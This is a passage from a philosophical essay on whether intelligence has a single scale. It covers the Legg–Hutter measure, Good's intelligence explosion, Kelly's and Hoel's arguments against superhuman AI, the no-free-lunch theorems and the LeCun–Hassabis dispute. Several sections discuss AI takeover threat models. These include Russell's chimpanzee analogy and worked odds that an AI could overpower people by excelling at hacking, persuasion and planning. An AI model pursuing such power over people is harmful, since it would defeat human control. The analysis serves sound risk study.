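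*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) later showed how bad the problem could be by examining AIXI, an ideal agent that Hutter had designed to get the highest possible score. No computer could run AIXI exactly, but it marks the top of the scale. AIXI also needs a reference machine, because it uses the same weights to guess which environment it is in. It gets the top score only if the scale uses the same machine.

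The proof uses an environment in which AIXI's first action leads to a reward of 0 forever, while any other first action leads to a reward of 1 forever. We can choose a reference machine that gives this environment 99.9% of the total weight. AIXI then scores at most 0.001, and any agent that starts with a different action scores at least 0.999. With another choice of machine, an agent that does nothing comes as close as we like to the top score, because nearly all the weight goes to environments that punish doing anything.

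Leike and Hutter conclude that the measure is "entirely subjective". Their machines are contrived, and they say such machines should count as unnatural. But it is hard to say what makes a machine natural. We could require it to have a short translation program to some standard machine, but then we would have to choose that standard. An attempt to find the most natural machines by studying how easily each imitates the others also failed.

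Dominance doesn't depend on weights, but another of their results shows that it can't rank agents if the list includes every environment that a computer could simulate. No agent then dominates any other, and even the random agent does better than AIXI in some environment. To see why, suppose two agents behave alike for a while and then choose different actions. Some environment leads them to that point, then rewards one of the two actions forever and punishes the other.

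These proofs show that mathematics can't supply the weights, though sensible people may still agree that a person is more capable than a mouse. Somebody has to decide which environments matter, and simplicity may not be a good reason for choosing them. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) points out that almost all environments have a complexity above 100, but that an agent's score depends almost entirely on those at or below 100. Someone who wants to know how an AI would cope in a hospital or a war has little reason to weight environments by simplicity.

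The measure is also hard to apply. No program can calculate the complexity of every environment, and *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls the original a theoretical definition unsuitable for evaluating real agents directly. Legg and Hutter suggested sampling environments at random, which would give an estimate but still require a choice of machine.

### Good's intelligence explosion

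The argument that AI could cause an "intelligence explosion" seems to need a scale of intelligence more than any ranking of existing minds does. In 1965, the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses even the cleverest person in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one such activity, so he argued that an ultraintelligent machine could design a better machine than people can. That machine could design an even better one, and the resulting explosion would leave people far behind.

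Good's definition requires only dominance, because his machine beats people at everything. He needs a scale when he repeats the step, because each machine must be better than the last in the same sense of "better", or the improvements may not add up. Suppose three machines have these scores on three abilities: P (3, 2, 1), Q (2, 1, 3) and R (1, 3, 2). Q beats R on two of the three abilities, P beats Q on two, and R beats P on two. An engineer who always replaced a machine with one that was better at most of the abilities could go from R to Q to P and back to R.

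The philosopher David Chalmers set out Good's argument more carefully in *The Singularity* (2010). His first version also relies on a scale. It assumes that increases in intelligence bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. It also describes a superintelligent machine as at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse, which is a claim about distances on Yudkowsky's line.

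Chalmers then restated the argument without assuming that intelligence is a single measurable quantity. He replaced intelligence with any *self-amplifying* capacity G, meaning that a system with more G is proportionately better at creating systems with more G. He assumed that people can create a system with more G than they have themselves, and that large enough increases in G bring increases in some other capacity we care about, H. If nothing gets in the way, both G and H will explode. For example, G might be programming ability, and H might be some kind of reasoning.

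This is an improvement because the argument requires only one ability that can be used to improve itself, so nobody has to rank programmers against poets or mice against octopuses. Someone who completely rejects the scalar view can still accept that such an ability might exist.

The comparison still requires some measurement, though, because "proportionately" refers to amounts. If each generation of programs is 10% better at programming than the last, the fiftieth is about 117 times as good as the starting point. But if the gains halve each time, from 10% to 5% to 2.5%, the programs never get more than about 21% better than the starting point. Whether the gains shrink depends partly on the units. Programming ability may show steady gains when measured by the time needed to finish a set task but shrinking gains when measured by the number of errors, though both can be observed.

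The link between G and H may also fail, as Chalmers recognised. Programs might become better and better at writing programs without getting better at science or politics. That would be an explosion of programming ability, but not the intelligence explosion Good predicted. The multidimensional view leaves open whether such links exist, but if it is right, we can't assume they do just because we use the word "intelligence" for both abilities.

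### Power and architecture

Someone who takes the architectural view can rank minds by power without contradiction. Legg and Hutter's definition places no limits on an agent's inner workings, and they say they don't care whether those workings look intelligent. They accept that very different designs may get the same score. Sloman also accepted such measurements for practical purposes.

Differences in mechanism can also produce differences in power. In another of Legg and Hutter's environments, an agent at the bottom of a playground slide gets a small reward for each step it rests. Climbing earns nothing, but sliding down on the next step earns more than five times as much as resting for both steps. A program that considers only the next reward will stay at the bottom, apart from the occasional random move, and one that considers the next two will climb. Their scores differ because one looks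 further ahead, but we couldn't learn that from the scores alone.

A ranking by power therefore can't replace studying architecture. Legg and Hutter's score covers all environments only because it is a definition. A real test covers only a few, so two systems can score equally on it and still perform differently elsewhere, as with the two multiplication programs.

A much more limited ranking would be enough for Yudkowsky's main purpose. He wrote that if an AI hacks into the internet and wipes out humanity, people who said it wasn't "really intelligent" are still dead. That warning depends on whether the AI could get its way against people trying to stop it, with the computers, money and machinery it could actually use. It doesn't depend on where the AI belongs on a line with mice and Einstein, or on whether there is such a line. An AI might be able to overcome that opposition while being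 worse than a child at many other things.

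## If intelligence has many dimensions, is "smarter than humans" meaningless?

Kevin Kelly, the founding editor of *Wired*, thinks "smarter than humans" is meaningless. In April 2017 he published *The Myth of a Superhuman AI*, which the magazine ran as *The AI Cargo Cult*. Some people fear that AI will become so much smarter than us that it will take all our jobs and drive us extinct. Kelly argued that this fear rests on five assumptions with no evidence behind them, and he offered a counterclaim to each.

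| Assumption | Kelly's counterclaim |
|---|---|
| AI is already getting smarter than us, at an exponential rate | Intelligence has more than one dimension, so "smarter than humans" means nothing |
| We will give AI a general-purpose intelligence like our own | People don't have general-purpose minds, and AIs won't either |
| We can make human intelligence in silicon | Cost will limit how well other materials can reproduce human thinking |
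| Intelligence can grow without limit | The dimensions of intelligence are finite |
| A superintelligence could solve most of our problems | Intelligence is only one factor in progress |

Most of Kelly's counterclaims are predictions about AI that could turn out true or false. But if "smarter than humans" is meaningless, there is nothing to predict, and he hardly needs the rest of his argument.

### Kelly's case against the ladder

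Kelly compares the usual picture of intelligence to a scale of loudness. A small animal is at the quiet end and a genius at the loud end, so it is easy to imagine an AI that is louder still. He thinks this repeats the old ladder of nature, which puts fish below reptiles, reptiles below mammals, and people at the top. He prefers a chart by David Hillis of the University of Texas that shows the history of life as a disk, with the earliest organisms at the centre and all living species on the rim. Kelly says bacteria and cockroaches are as highly evolved as we are, because their ancestors have also reproduced successfully for three billion years.

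The disk is a good reply to the idea that evolution progresses towards humans, but it proves little about intelligence. Two species can both be on the rim even though one is better at something, as cheetahs are faster than tortoises.

Kelly's other argument is a challenge to rank eight animals by intelligence. They include an octopus, a parrot, a squirrel and a blue whale. If intelligence is one dimension, we should be able to put them in the right order. He says there is no scientific evidence for any such order, only many separate measures of different kinds of thinking. Anyone who accepts the challenge has to defend one order out of 40,320. But a partial order could still clearly rank some of the 28 pairs of animals, even without a clear order for all eight.

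Kelly calls intelligence a "combinatorial continuum" because he thinks a mind combines many types of thinking, each a continuum, as a symphony combines instruments. A squirrel can remember where it buried thousands of acorns, and a calculator beats us at arithmetic. He expects engineers to invent types of thinking that don't exist in nature, just as they invented aeroplanes with fixed wings and propellers instead of copying birds' flapping. He would therefore rather call AI different than smarter.

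An AI could easily be both unlike a human mind and smarter than one. An airliner flies unlike any bird and is faster than all of them, though it can't land on a branch. *Xeno-Interpretability* (2026), a paper on how AI minds may be alien, notes that researchers can treat an AI as radically non-human and still compare it with people at reasoning, planning or learning.

### Where Kelly and Sloman differ

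Kelly and Sloman both reject a single scale of intelligence, place human minds in a small part of a large space, and expect some minds to be extreme in particular ways. They disagree about how that space is structured. For Kelly, each type of thinking is a continuum, so a moth without a planning mechanism would just have very little planning. Sloman would say that a discontinuity separates the moth from a person. In the terms used here, Kelly takes the multidimensional view and Sloman the architectural one.

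Kelly doesn't always keep to his own view, however. He compares a new type of thinking to the propeller, which isn't just a greater amount of flapping, so thinking that new would be a discontinuity. He also lists 26 kinds of mind that people might think exceed ours, including a self-aware mind that can't solve general problems and a mind that can imagine a greater mind but can't make one. Sloman's view suits this list better, because many of these minds differ in which abilities they have.

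Kelly's continua make it easier than Sloman's account does to say that one mind is smarter than another. If every mind has some position on every dimension, we can always ask whether one is ahead on all of them. On Sloman's account, some of those comparisons may be undefined, like the speed at which a computer without a file manager organises its files. The first mind on Kelly's list is "like a human mind, just faster in answering". It would give the same answers as we do, but sooner, so it would be ahead of us on speed and behind on nothing, and we could sensibly call it superior.

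### Better at every skill

In *Multiple Intelligences, and Superintelligence* (2017), the computer scientist Ed Felten disputed Kelly's inference that "smarter than humans" is meaningless if intelligence has many dimensions. He had no settled opinion on whether intelligence does have many dimensions, and thought it an open question whether machine intelligence would remain a bundle of separate capabilities. His example was playing centre field in baseball, which takes running, throwing, hitting accurately and hitting with power. Every major-league centre fielder is vastly better at it than Felten because they beat him at every one of these skills.

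Felten's reply depends on Strong Pareto, the principle that if one thing dominates another, it is also better overall. Hedden and Muñoz defend this principle against recent counterexamples in *Dimensions of Value*. It doesn't rank two professionals when one runs faster and the other hits with more power, but Felten can be worse than both even if neither is better than the other.

Many meaningful words have several dimensions. Hedden and Nebel, in *Multidimensional Concepts and Disparate Scale Types*, give the example of "democratic", which depends on elections, turnout, civil liberties and the independence of judges, among other things. It may be hard to say which of two countries is more democratic if one has higher turnout and the other has more independent judges. But a country with elections, civil liberties and independent judges is more democratic than a country with none of these.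 D'Ambrosio and Hedden (2023), in *Multidimensional Adjectives*, try to work out how the meaning of such words depends on their dimensions, which assumes that the words have meaning.

*On the Impossibility of Supersized Machines* (2017) parodies arguments like Kelly's by pretending to prove that machines can never be larger than people. The mock argument is that nobody can say what "human-level largeness" is, because it might mean height, volume or weight, and people vary in all three. Any future machine will therefore be larger than us by some measures and smaller by others. But a container ship is larger than a person by all three measures, so a comparison isn't meaningless just because there are several ways to measure it. Kelly could answer that height, volume and weight are correlated because enlarging a solid object increases all three, and that nobody has found a similar reason for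 all types of thinking to be correlated.

We know pretty well which skills make a good centre fielder, and we can measure them objectively. A reader of Felten's post asked whether we understand intelligence equally well. The reader also suspected that if machines and people have different kinds of intelligence, we are using two notions of it, and people who proclaim machines superior have changed the rules.

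This objection is serious because whether one mind dominates another depends on which abilities are listed. Adding an ability can end that dominance, as it did earlier when mind C lost its dominance over B. If nobody has a complete list of mental skills, nobody can be certain that a machine beats us at all of them. That makes the claim hard to verify, but not meaningless. A baseball club can find out whether Felten should play centre field by letting him play there, without listing the skills he needs. Similarly, we can compare how well people and machines diagnose diseases or negotiate contracts without knowing which mental skills they use. We can judge both by the same rules because the job is the same whoever does it. People can still disagree about which jobs to include.

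### What Bostrom's definition requires

The philosopher Nick Bostrom, whose graph Kelly attacks, defines superintelligence in terms of such a list. In *How Long Before Superintelligence?*, Bostrom (1998) described it as an intellect that far outdoes the best human brains "in practically every field", including social skills and wisdom as well as science. He excluded companies and the scientific community because, although they can do things no individual can, they are much worse than a person in many fields. For example, nobody can have a real-time conversation with the scientific community. His 2014 book *Superintelligence* defines it as an intellect that "greatly exceeds the cognitive performance of humans in virtually all domains of interest".

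Neither definition needs a total score. We can check one field at a time, so we never have to decide how many points of chemistry make up for a point of social skill. The result is close to dominance, except that "virtually all" allows a few exceptions and "greatly" means that a small lead in each field isn't enough.

In *Superintelligent* (2016), Yudkowsky is stricter about exceptions and requires a superintelligence to do well in every cognitive domain. He allows for ties where nobody could do better. For example, a superintelligence can't beat a careful person at noughts and crosses, so it only has to play perfectly.

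Choosing the "domains of interest" does require a judgement, because leaving a domain off the list amounts to giving it no weight. A squirrel would presumably include remembering where nuts are, which humans do poorly. Still, people who agree on a list don't have to agree on anything else, such as how to weight the domains on it.

Kelly had some reason to think Bostrom believed in a single line. Elsewhere in the same book, Bostrom writes that AI is below the human baseline "on any reasonable metric of general intellectual ability", and imagines it reaching parity first with one person and then with all of humanity combined. An AI with very uneven abilities might never be level with a person in any clear sense, so Kelly's argument is a fair objection to those milestones, though not to the definition.

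The psychologist Steven Pinker made a similar argument in a 2022 debate with the computer scientist Scott Aaronson. Pinker had called superintelligence incoherent. In *More AI debate between me and Steven Pinker!*, he explained that we could define it and even recognise it, just as we could Superman's powers. He meant that we will almost certainly never meet it, because it comes from our imagination and not from any understanding of how things work. Aaronson replied that this departed greatly from what he had understood Pinker to be saying. Something can be impossible to build even though we know exactly what it would be. He also imagined a nineteenth-century sceptic asking why anyone would expect one device to play music, keep a calendar and do difficult calculations.

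Kelly ends up in much the same position. He predicts that "no one entity will do all we do better", and we can understand that prediction only if we know what such an entity would be like. He also admits that he could be wrong and says the chance of some kind of AI singularity is "greater than zero", which would make no sense if the idea were meaningless. So by the end he is arguing that superhuman AI is very unlikely, partly because of trade-offs and limits.

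### The odds of being better at everything

How unlikely it is depends on how many abilities there are and whether they vary together. Suppose we pick two minds at random and compare them on *d* abilities that vary independently, with no ties. The first mind has a 1 in 2 chance of being better at each ability, so its chance of being better at all of them is 2^(−*d*). The second mind has the same chance. The chance that one of them dominates the other is therefore

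2 × 2^(−*d*) = 2^(1−*d*).

For ten abilities that is 1 in 512. This might support Kelly if developers picked an AI at random, but they can see where it does badly and work on that. Suppose they reach a point where, for each ability, there is a 99% chance that the AI has passed people. If these chances are independent, the probability that it has passed people at all *d* abilities is 0.99^*d*.

| Number of abilities | Chance that one of two random minds dominates | Chance that the AI has passed people at everything |
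|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 in 2 | 98% |
| 10 | 1 in 512 | 90% |
| 100 | about 1 in 6 × 10^29 | 37% |

So even a very capable AI will probably be worse than us at something if the list is long. But Bostrom only requires it to pass us in "virtually all" domains. If we take that to mean at least 95 of the 100, the AI has a more than 99.9% chance of meeting the standard, compared with 37% if it had to pass us in all 100.

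These figures also assume that the abilities are independent. If they rose and fell together perfectly, one of any two random minds would dominate the other, and the AI would have a 99% chance of passing us at all 100 abilities.

For an intermediate case, suppose that half of the variation in each ability comes from a factor that all the abilities share, so any two abilities have a correlation of 0.5. When we compare two minds on ten abilities, the first has one advantage or disadvantage from the shared factor and a separate one in each ability. It wins on all ten only if its shared advantage is larger than its worst separate disadvantage. This means the shared advantage must be the largest of eleven random numbers from the same distribution, which has a chance of 1 in 11. The other mind has the same chance, so the probability that one of them dominates is 2/11, or about 18%, compared with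 0.2% when the abilities are uncorrelated.

With 100 abilities the chance falls to 2/101, or about 2%, which is still far greater than before. If the abilities trade off against each other instead, dominance becomes rarer. It never happens when there are only two abilities and being better at one always means being worse at the other.

### Strange intelligence

In *Artificial Intelligence as Strange Intelligence* (2026), the philosophers Kendra Chilson and Eric Schwitzgebel defend a more careful version of Kelly's view. They define intelligence as the capacity to use information to achieve goals in environments, and they consider it more general if it covers a broader range of goals and environments. On this definition, general intelligence is a matter of degree, but along a huge number of dimensions, and any way of sorting all the goals and environments into types and weighing them against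 each other would be arbitrary.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel imagine someone trying to measure intelligence with a single number. This person divides thinking into types of task, gives each a weight, tests a system on all of them and combines the results, perhaps with a penalty for doing very badly at anything important. Under this model, Model X, the system has an intelligence of 3.56. They say there will always be a Model Y that is about as plausible and gives a very different number.

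Unlike Kelly, they don't think this makes every comparison meaningless. They say chess programs and self-driving cars are narrower than people "by almost any plausible metric of narrowness". We can say this if the plausible ways of measuring agree, even without dominance or one correct set of weights.

For example, of the two minds that couldn't be ranked earlier, A was better at navigation and B at language, and A came out ahead whenever navigation had more than 4/9 of the weight. Suppose a shipping company is hiring one of them, and its managers would give navigation anywhere from 0.5 to 0.8 of the weight. They will all choose A, although A doesn't dominate B and they disagree about how much better A is. If some managers would give navigation only 0.2, they will choose B, and the group won't agree. "Smarter" seems to work the same way, with a clear order for some pairs of minds and an order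 that depends on what we care about for others.

Chilson and Schwitzgebel call intelligence like ours "familiar" and AI's "strange". An intelligence can be familiar outwardly, if it acts as we do, or inwardly, if it uses the same mechanisms. They find octopuses stranger than dogs, and AI stranger still because it isn't an animal that has to find food and mates. Following the philosopher Susan Schneider, they expect AIs to combine superhuman abilities with surprising deficits. An AI might therefore become extremely capable without ever going through a humanlike stage, so anyone waiting for that stage as a warning would not get one.

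A strange intelligence is easy to misjudge from a single test. Researchers can make an image-recognition program mistake one object for another by altering a picture in ways people can't see. Some critics conclude that such programs understand nothing. Chilson and Schwitzgebel point out that optical illusions fool us too, and we don't take this as evidence that we lack general intelligence. They also don't read much into an AI's high score on an IQ test. Even if the test puzzles are a good sign of broader abilities in people, they may not be in AI.

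They also predict that we will probably stay ahead of AI at some things as long as its architecture differs from ours. This doesn't follow from the lack of a single scale, and a difference in architecture is only weak evidence for it. A pocket calculator works nothing like a brain, but we can't beat it at multiplying four-digit numbers. An AI can also gain mechanisms, or use a separate program for tasks it does badly. The prediction may be right, but we would have to check it one ability at a time.

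### Does danger require dominance?

The computer scientist Stuart Russell argues that an AI could threaten us without beating us at everything. In *Many Experts Say We Shouldn’t Worry About Superintelligent AI. They’re Wrong* (2019), he agrees with Kelly that intelligence has many dimensions, and says it is quite meaningless to compare the intelligence of the Go program AlphaGo with that of Google's search engine. He also thinks a machine could exceed us in all relevant dimensions, but says he doesn't need to assume that. Chimpanzees probably have better short-term memory than people, even for strings of digits, so by Kelly's standard we aren't smarter than chimpanzees. Russell writes that this is "cold comfort" to the chimpanzees, because they survive only as long as we let them.

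The example shows that one species can have power over another without being better in every ability. It is weaker evidence about which abilities matter. An unarmed person would probably lose a fight with a chimpanzee. We have power over chimpanzees because of guns, vehicles and governments, which took huge numbers of people many generations to develop. So the comparison involves more than one human mind and one chimpanzee mind. An AI wouldn't have to repeat that history, since it could learn from what people have written and use what they have built, but it would still need some way to get control of those tools and institutions.

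Suppose an AI could overpower people if it were better than them at five things, such as breaking into computers, persuading others and making long-term plans. If it has a 90% chance of being better at each, and these chances are independent, it has a 59% chance of being better at all five. With the same odds, its chance of being better than people at 100 things is about 1 in 38,000. So even if we were nearly certain that AI would always be worse than people at something, we couldn't conclude that it was safe.

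The same arithmetic can also favour us, because an AI that needs all five abilities fails if it lacks one. If it couldn't maintain the power stations it runs on, for instance, it would still depend on people, however good it was at everything else.

AGI Friday's *Does It Matter That Intelligence Isn't One-Dimensional?*, a 2025 newsletter post, defines human-level AI as the point when we can no longer find ways in which AI is less capable than people. Its author admits that adult humans aren't smarter than chimpanzees in literally every way, but says the argument doesn't need them to be. To the author, the frightening ability is reshaping the world, as people do when they irrigate deserts or eradicate diseases. A reader replied that any AI trying to do something really big would get tangled up in tasks it was very bad at, though it might learn to avoid some of them, as people learn to turn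 on the lights when they enter a dark room. The reader thought this would make an AI catastrophe look weirder than most people imagine, but wouldn't eliminate the risk.

Yudkowsky also doubts that superintelligence is the right threshold. He expects many or most of the problems in controlling AI to appear before an AI is better than us in every domain, and recommends working out which ability causes each problem. We can do that without deciding whether the AI is smarter than people overall.

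Kelly doesn't dismiss all concerns about superintelligence, although Russell says that Kelly's argument wipes them away "in a single stroke". Kelly calls superhuman AI a remote threat worth considering, and agrees that we should design AIs to be friendly. He expects hundreds of new kinds of AI, many of which will exceed us in some dimensions. His first counterclaim gives no reason to think those dimensions won't include breaking into computers or persuading people.

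## Must a mind that is strong in some ways be weak in others?

Kelly's prediction that no single AI will do everything better than we do depends on his second counterclaim. If abilities were merely separate, a machine could still surpass us in one after another. His prediction requires that improving one ability weakens another.

Kevin Kelly argues that a mind strong in some ways must be weak in others, citing the engineering maxim that "you cannot optimize every dimension." In an essay on his blog, The Technium, he imagines a mind like a Swiss Army knife, which does many things passably and none very well, and says specialised agents will always beat it. He thinks our own minds are specialised too, because they evolved to keep one species alive on one planet. He also notes that after 200 years of industrial machines, machines as a class can outrun us, lift more and cut more precisely, but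 no single machine can beat an average person at everything.

Kelly assumes the same principle in The Technium's *A Taxonomy of Minds*, an earlier set of notes. He writes that "trade offs rule" even among powerful minds, so no mind can do everything perfectly well. But a mind could be better than a person at everything without being perfect, and even if specialised machines outperformed it.

Suppose a mind has a fixed number of computing units to divide between navigation and language, and its score at each is the number of units it uses for it. A person has 10 units and uses 6 for navigation and 4 for language. Another mind with 10 units can beat the person at navigation only by using more than 6, which leaves fewer than 4 for language. So Kelly is right about minds with equal resources. But a machine with 30 units can use 15 for each and beat the person at both. It still can't improve at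 one without getting worse at the other, and it loses at language to a machine that uses all 30 units for language.

So trade-offs keep us ahead at something only if AIs have no more resources than we do, or if we are already close to the limit of what any mind can do. Kelly's fourth counterclaim might support the second condition. He argues that every dimension of intelligence must have a limit, since temperature and speed do, and asks, "Why can't we be at the maximum?" But he also says that calculators and search engines exceed us in some dimensions, so we are not at the maximum in those. He gives no evidence that we are near it in the others.

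### Hoel's superorganism

The neuroscientist Erik Hoel made a fuller case in a July 2017 essay, which he later republished in his newsletter, The Intrinsic Perspective. He contrasts what he calls the deistic view, that intelligence runs along a single line from rocks to a godlike AI, with the evolutionary view, which he prefers. On the evolutionary view, each intelligence is adapted to a small part of the space of all problems, as a species is adapted to its niche.

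Hoel asks us to imagine a superorganism that is fitter in every environment than anything now living there. It would have to survive more heat than bacteria at deep-sea vents, reproduce faster than other bacteria and hunt better than a pack of orcas. We can define such a creature, but he thinks it is impossible, and he says the same about superintelligence. A change that helps an organism in one environment often, perhaps always, hurts it in others, and he expects the same of changes to a brain or a neural network.

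The comparison sets a much harder test than Bostrom's definition, because the superorganism has to beat the best specialist in each environment, whereas a superintelligence only has to beat one species, humans. One reader of Hoel's essay remarked that people are better than lizards at a huge variety of problems, whatever trade-offs exist. The reader also pointed out that an algorithm can be useless at everything. Such an algorithm could improve at everything at once until it reached a boundary where getting better at one thing meant getting worse at another, and people could be a long way from that boundary. The reader added that speed has a limit too, but a machine can be much slower than light and still very fast by human standards.

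Hoel's evidence from AI has weakened since 2017. He cited research by Julian Togelius in which no game-playing program did well across a whole range of computer games, and noted that a network trained for one task usually did badly at another. In a later note, he accepts that single agents now do very well at several tasks, without the switching between modules he had described. He expects to see AI as general as a person in his lifetime, though he still thinks true superintelligence is impossible.

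### The "no free lunch" theorem

Hoel also draws on a result from Wolpert and Macready (1997), who proved in *No Free Lunch Theorems for Optimization* that any two search methods do equally well on average over all possible problems. A search method is a rule for choosing which possibility to examine next, given the results so far. If one method beats another on some problems, it must do correspondingly worse on the rest.

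In a simple example, a searcher may open two of three drawers, each of which either holds a coin or is empty. Two methods start with the left drawer. The neighbour method assumes that neighbouring drawers are alike, so it opens the middle drawer next if it has found a coin and the right drawer if it hasn't. The contrary method makes the opposite choice in each case.

| Left, middle, right | Coins found by the neighbour method | Coins found by the contrary method |
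|---|---|---|
| empty, empty, empty | 0 | 0 |
| empty, empty, coin | 1 | 0 |
| empty, coin, empty | 0 | 1 |
| empty, coin, coin | 1 | 1 |
| coin, empty, empty | 1 | 1 |
| coin, empty, coin | 1 | 2 |
| coin, coin, empty | 2 | 1 |
| coin, coin, coin | 2 | 2 |
| Total | 8 | 8 |

Both methods find one coin on average, and no other rule can do better. After the searcher has opened the left drawer, four arrangements are still possible. The middle and right drawers each have a coin in two of them, so it doesn't matter which one the searcher opens next. Opening drawers at random would also find one coin on average.

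The tie depends on counting all eight arrangements equally. Suppose that whoever fills the drawers never puts a coin between two empty drawers or an empty drawer between two coins. Across the six remaining arrangements, the neighbour method finds seven coins and the contrary method finds five. The real world has many regularities like this. The ground one step away is usually about as high as the ground here, and a dog that bit someone yesterday is more likely than most dogs to bite someone today.

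If every possibility were equally likely, nobody could learn anything, because the past would give no clue to the future. *Statistical Learning Theory* (2008) describes the equivalent result for programs that learn to sort things into classes. Averaged over every way the data might be distributed, no such program does better on new cases than random guessing. General-purpose programs and specialised ones therefore do equally badly. If this average described our world, the theorem would rule out human intelligence as well as superhuman AI.

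*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (2022) critically examines the assumption that all learning situations are equally likely. In *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (2020), David Wolpert calls this equal weighting a tool for proving results and doesn't ask anyone to believe it. But he also warns that it isn't enough to say the real world is uneven, because we have to know that it is uneven in a way that suits our method. If drawers always alternated between holding a coin and being empty, that would be a regularity, but it would favor a method that expects each drawer to differ from the last.

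But people and AIs live in the same world. To beat us at everything we care about, an AI would need to fit this world's regularities better than we do, and the theorem allows that if the AI does worse in worlds that don't exist. The theorem also compares methods only by what they find after examining the same number of possibilities, so it doesn't limit a machine that can examine more. A searcher who opens all three drawers finds 1.5 coins on average, and never fewer than someone who opens two.

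Hoel recognises that the theorem covers all possible problems without weighing how likely they are, so he doesn't rely on it directly. He treats it as one example of a broader "No Free Lunch principle" that applies to evolution, learning and engineering. But that principle needs its own evidence from organisms and machines, and that evidence can't show that every improvement makes something else worse.

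### Limits of brains and limits of machines

The blogger Kaura answered Kelly and Hoel in *There are no free lunches, but organic lunches are super expensive*. Kaura accepts that nothing can be optimised for everything, but argues that human thinking is limited mostly because we are animals.

Human brains face several limits that don't apply directly to a computer in a warehouse. A larger brain would need more energy and produce more heat. It would also have to fit through the birth canal, which can't get much wider in a species that walks upright. A larger cortex would need longer connections, and signals travel along them slowly. Smaller, more tightly packed neurons might make us better at processing complex information, but ours are already close to the size at which they would start firing at random.

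Our evolutionary history also constrains our minds. Evolution finds improvements near the existing design, even if a much better one exists further away. It also selected people for having children, not for predicting and changing the world on a large scale. In a group, a likeable person can benefit from other people's intelligence without having much of their own. Kaura concludes that an AI could trade many abilities an animal needs for more useful ones.

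Kaura also argues that if abilities competed, people who were good at one thing would tend to be bad at others, and mostly they aren't. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because abilities could compete for resources inside each brain while some people had more resources than others. Similarly, rich people tend to have both bigger houses and more expensive cars, even though they can't spend the same money on both.

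These arguments show that the limits of brains are a poor guide to the limits of machines, but they don't show how far machines can go. Kaura admits that we don't know where machines' trade-offs lie. One of Kaura's readers mentioned that computers can't escape the minimum number of steps needed to sort a list. The same minimum applies to people, but computers can still sort much faster. Even with the best possible method, putting 1,000 names in order by comparing two at a time can take about 8,500 comparisons. That would take more than two hours for a person who made one comparison a second, and less than a hundred-thousandth of a second for a computer that made a billion a second.

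### Many specialists in one system

An AI can also contain many specialised parts and use whichever one suits the task. People do this to some extent, but Kaura points out that we have little control over it. If a good memory gets in the way of someone's creativity, they can't turn it off for a while. An AI might be able to, so many of its trade-offs could be temporary.

Some AI models already send each query to a specialised subset of their parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026), in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, take this as a sign that even seemingly general models work best by specialising internally. Training one network on several tasks can help if the tasks share a structure. But if they compete for the same capacity, the network may get worse at them, which researchers call negative transfer. Goldfeder,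 Wyder and colleagues therefore recommend using separate AIs to fold proteins and to fold laundry. But they allow an exception for a system with specialised parts, which weakens the case against a single system that does both.

A system made of specialized parts can choose the wrong part for a task. Suppose that each part gets 99% of tasks right in its own field and 40% elsewhere, and that the system picks the correct part 95% of the time. It will get about 96% of tasks right, which is worse than a specialist working in its own field but better than a person who gets 90% right. Errors in choosing matter more in long jobs. If a job requires ten such choices, the system has only a 60% chance of getting them all right. Raising the accuracy of each choice from 95% to 99% would increase that chance to 90%.

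The system also has to store the parts it isn't using and combine the results from the parts it is using. Another of Kaura's readers argued that if minds have to be intricate combinations of specialised parts, AI will improve gradually, because developers will have to work on the parts separately and will run into more bottlenecks. This is a reason to doubt a sudden intelligence explosion but, as the reader acknowledged, less of a reason to think that AI will never overtake us.

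Kelly describes the human mind as a society of minds and expects engineers to build more complex ones, so he can't easily object to an AI made of many parts. His claim that no one entity will do everything better than us may then depend on what we count as one entity.

### LeCun and Hassabis on general intelligence

Yann LeCun, who co-wrote the paper on specialisation, argued publicly about general intelligence with Demis Hassabis, chief executive of Google DeepMind, in December 2025. LeCun was then about to leave Meta. The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"* reports what each said.

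On a podcast, LeCun said "there is no such thing as general intelligence". He thinks people use the term to mean human-level intelligence, but that human intelligence is highly specialised. "We think of ourselves as being general, but it's simply an illusion," he said. For example, he thinks people play chess badly because we don't have enough memory to explore many possible moves.

Hassabis replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and was "confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence". He called brains "extremely general". He agreed that, because of the no free lunch theorem, any finite system has to specialise to some degree. But he wrote that a general architecture can in theory learn "anything computable given enough time and memory (and data)", and that brains come close to this. He also thought it was amazing that people, whose brains evolved for hunting and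 gathering, had invented chess at all.

In the paper that followed, Goldfeder, LeCun and their colleagues defined the two terms. *Universal* intelligence is the ability to act intelligently in every environment a computer could simulate, as in Legg and Hutter's definition. *General* intelligence, as Hassabis seems to use the term, is the ability to learn any computable task given enough time and resources. They say people have neither, because our finite memory, time and attention let us handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems.

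They are right that an ability someone has in theory may be of little use in practice. A person with enough paper could follow the steps of a chess program that examines ten million positions before each move, but at a minute per position, one move would take 19 years. Still, their standard is so strict that people and moths both fail it, even though people can learn far more than moths. Hassabis and LeCun agree that people can learn a great many things and that any finite system has to specialise. They disagree mainly about whether to call people's ability to learn "general".

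Hassabis has since described a more human standard. *被谷歌下架的哈萨比斯，对AGI改口了* (程, 2026) reports that by October 2026, when he was DeepMind's chairman, he expected artificial general intelligence within two to three years. He said it would need the full range of human thinking and the ability to have original ideas. His test is to give an AI only the science known before 1901 and see whether it can work out what Einstein published in 1905. LeCun denied that current language models are intelligent at all. The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity* reports LeCun's view that real intelligence consists of solving new problems without prior training.

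LeCun rejects the idea of general intelligence, but he isn't sceptical about superhuman AI. He and his co-authors want researchers to aim for "Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence", which could learn to do any human task better than people do, as well as useful tasks we can't do. Such an AI might have to forget how to fold laundry to learn how proteins fold. But software can be copied, so its owners could keep one copy for each job. LeCun's reason for not fearing such machines is instead that being intelligent doesn't make something want to dominate.

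### Can specialists protect us from a generalist?

Trade-offs rule out a finite mind that is as good as possible at everything. They also give reason to expect that a specialist will beat a generalist in the specialist's field if both have equal resources and equally good designs. But we can't infer from them whether a machine can beat people at everything, because its resources and design may be much better than ours.

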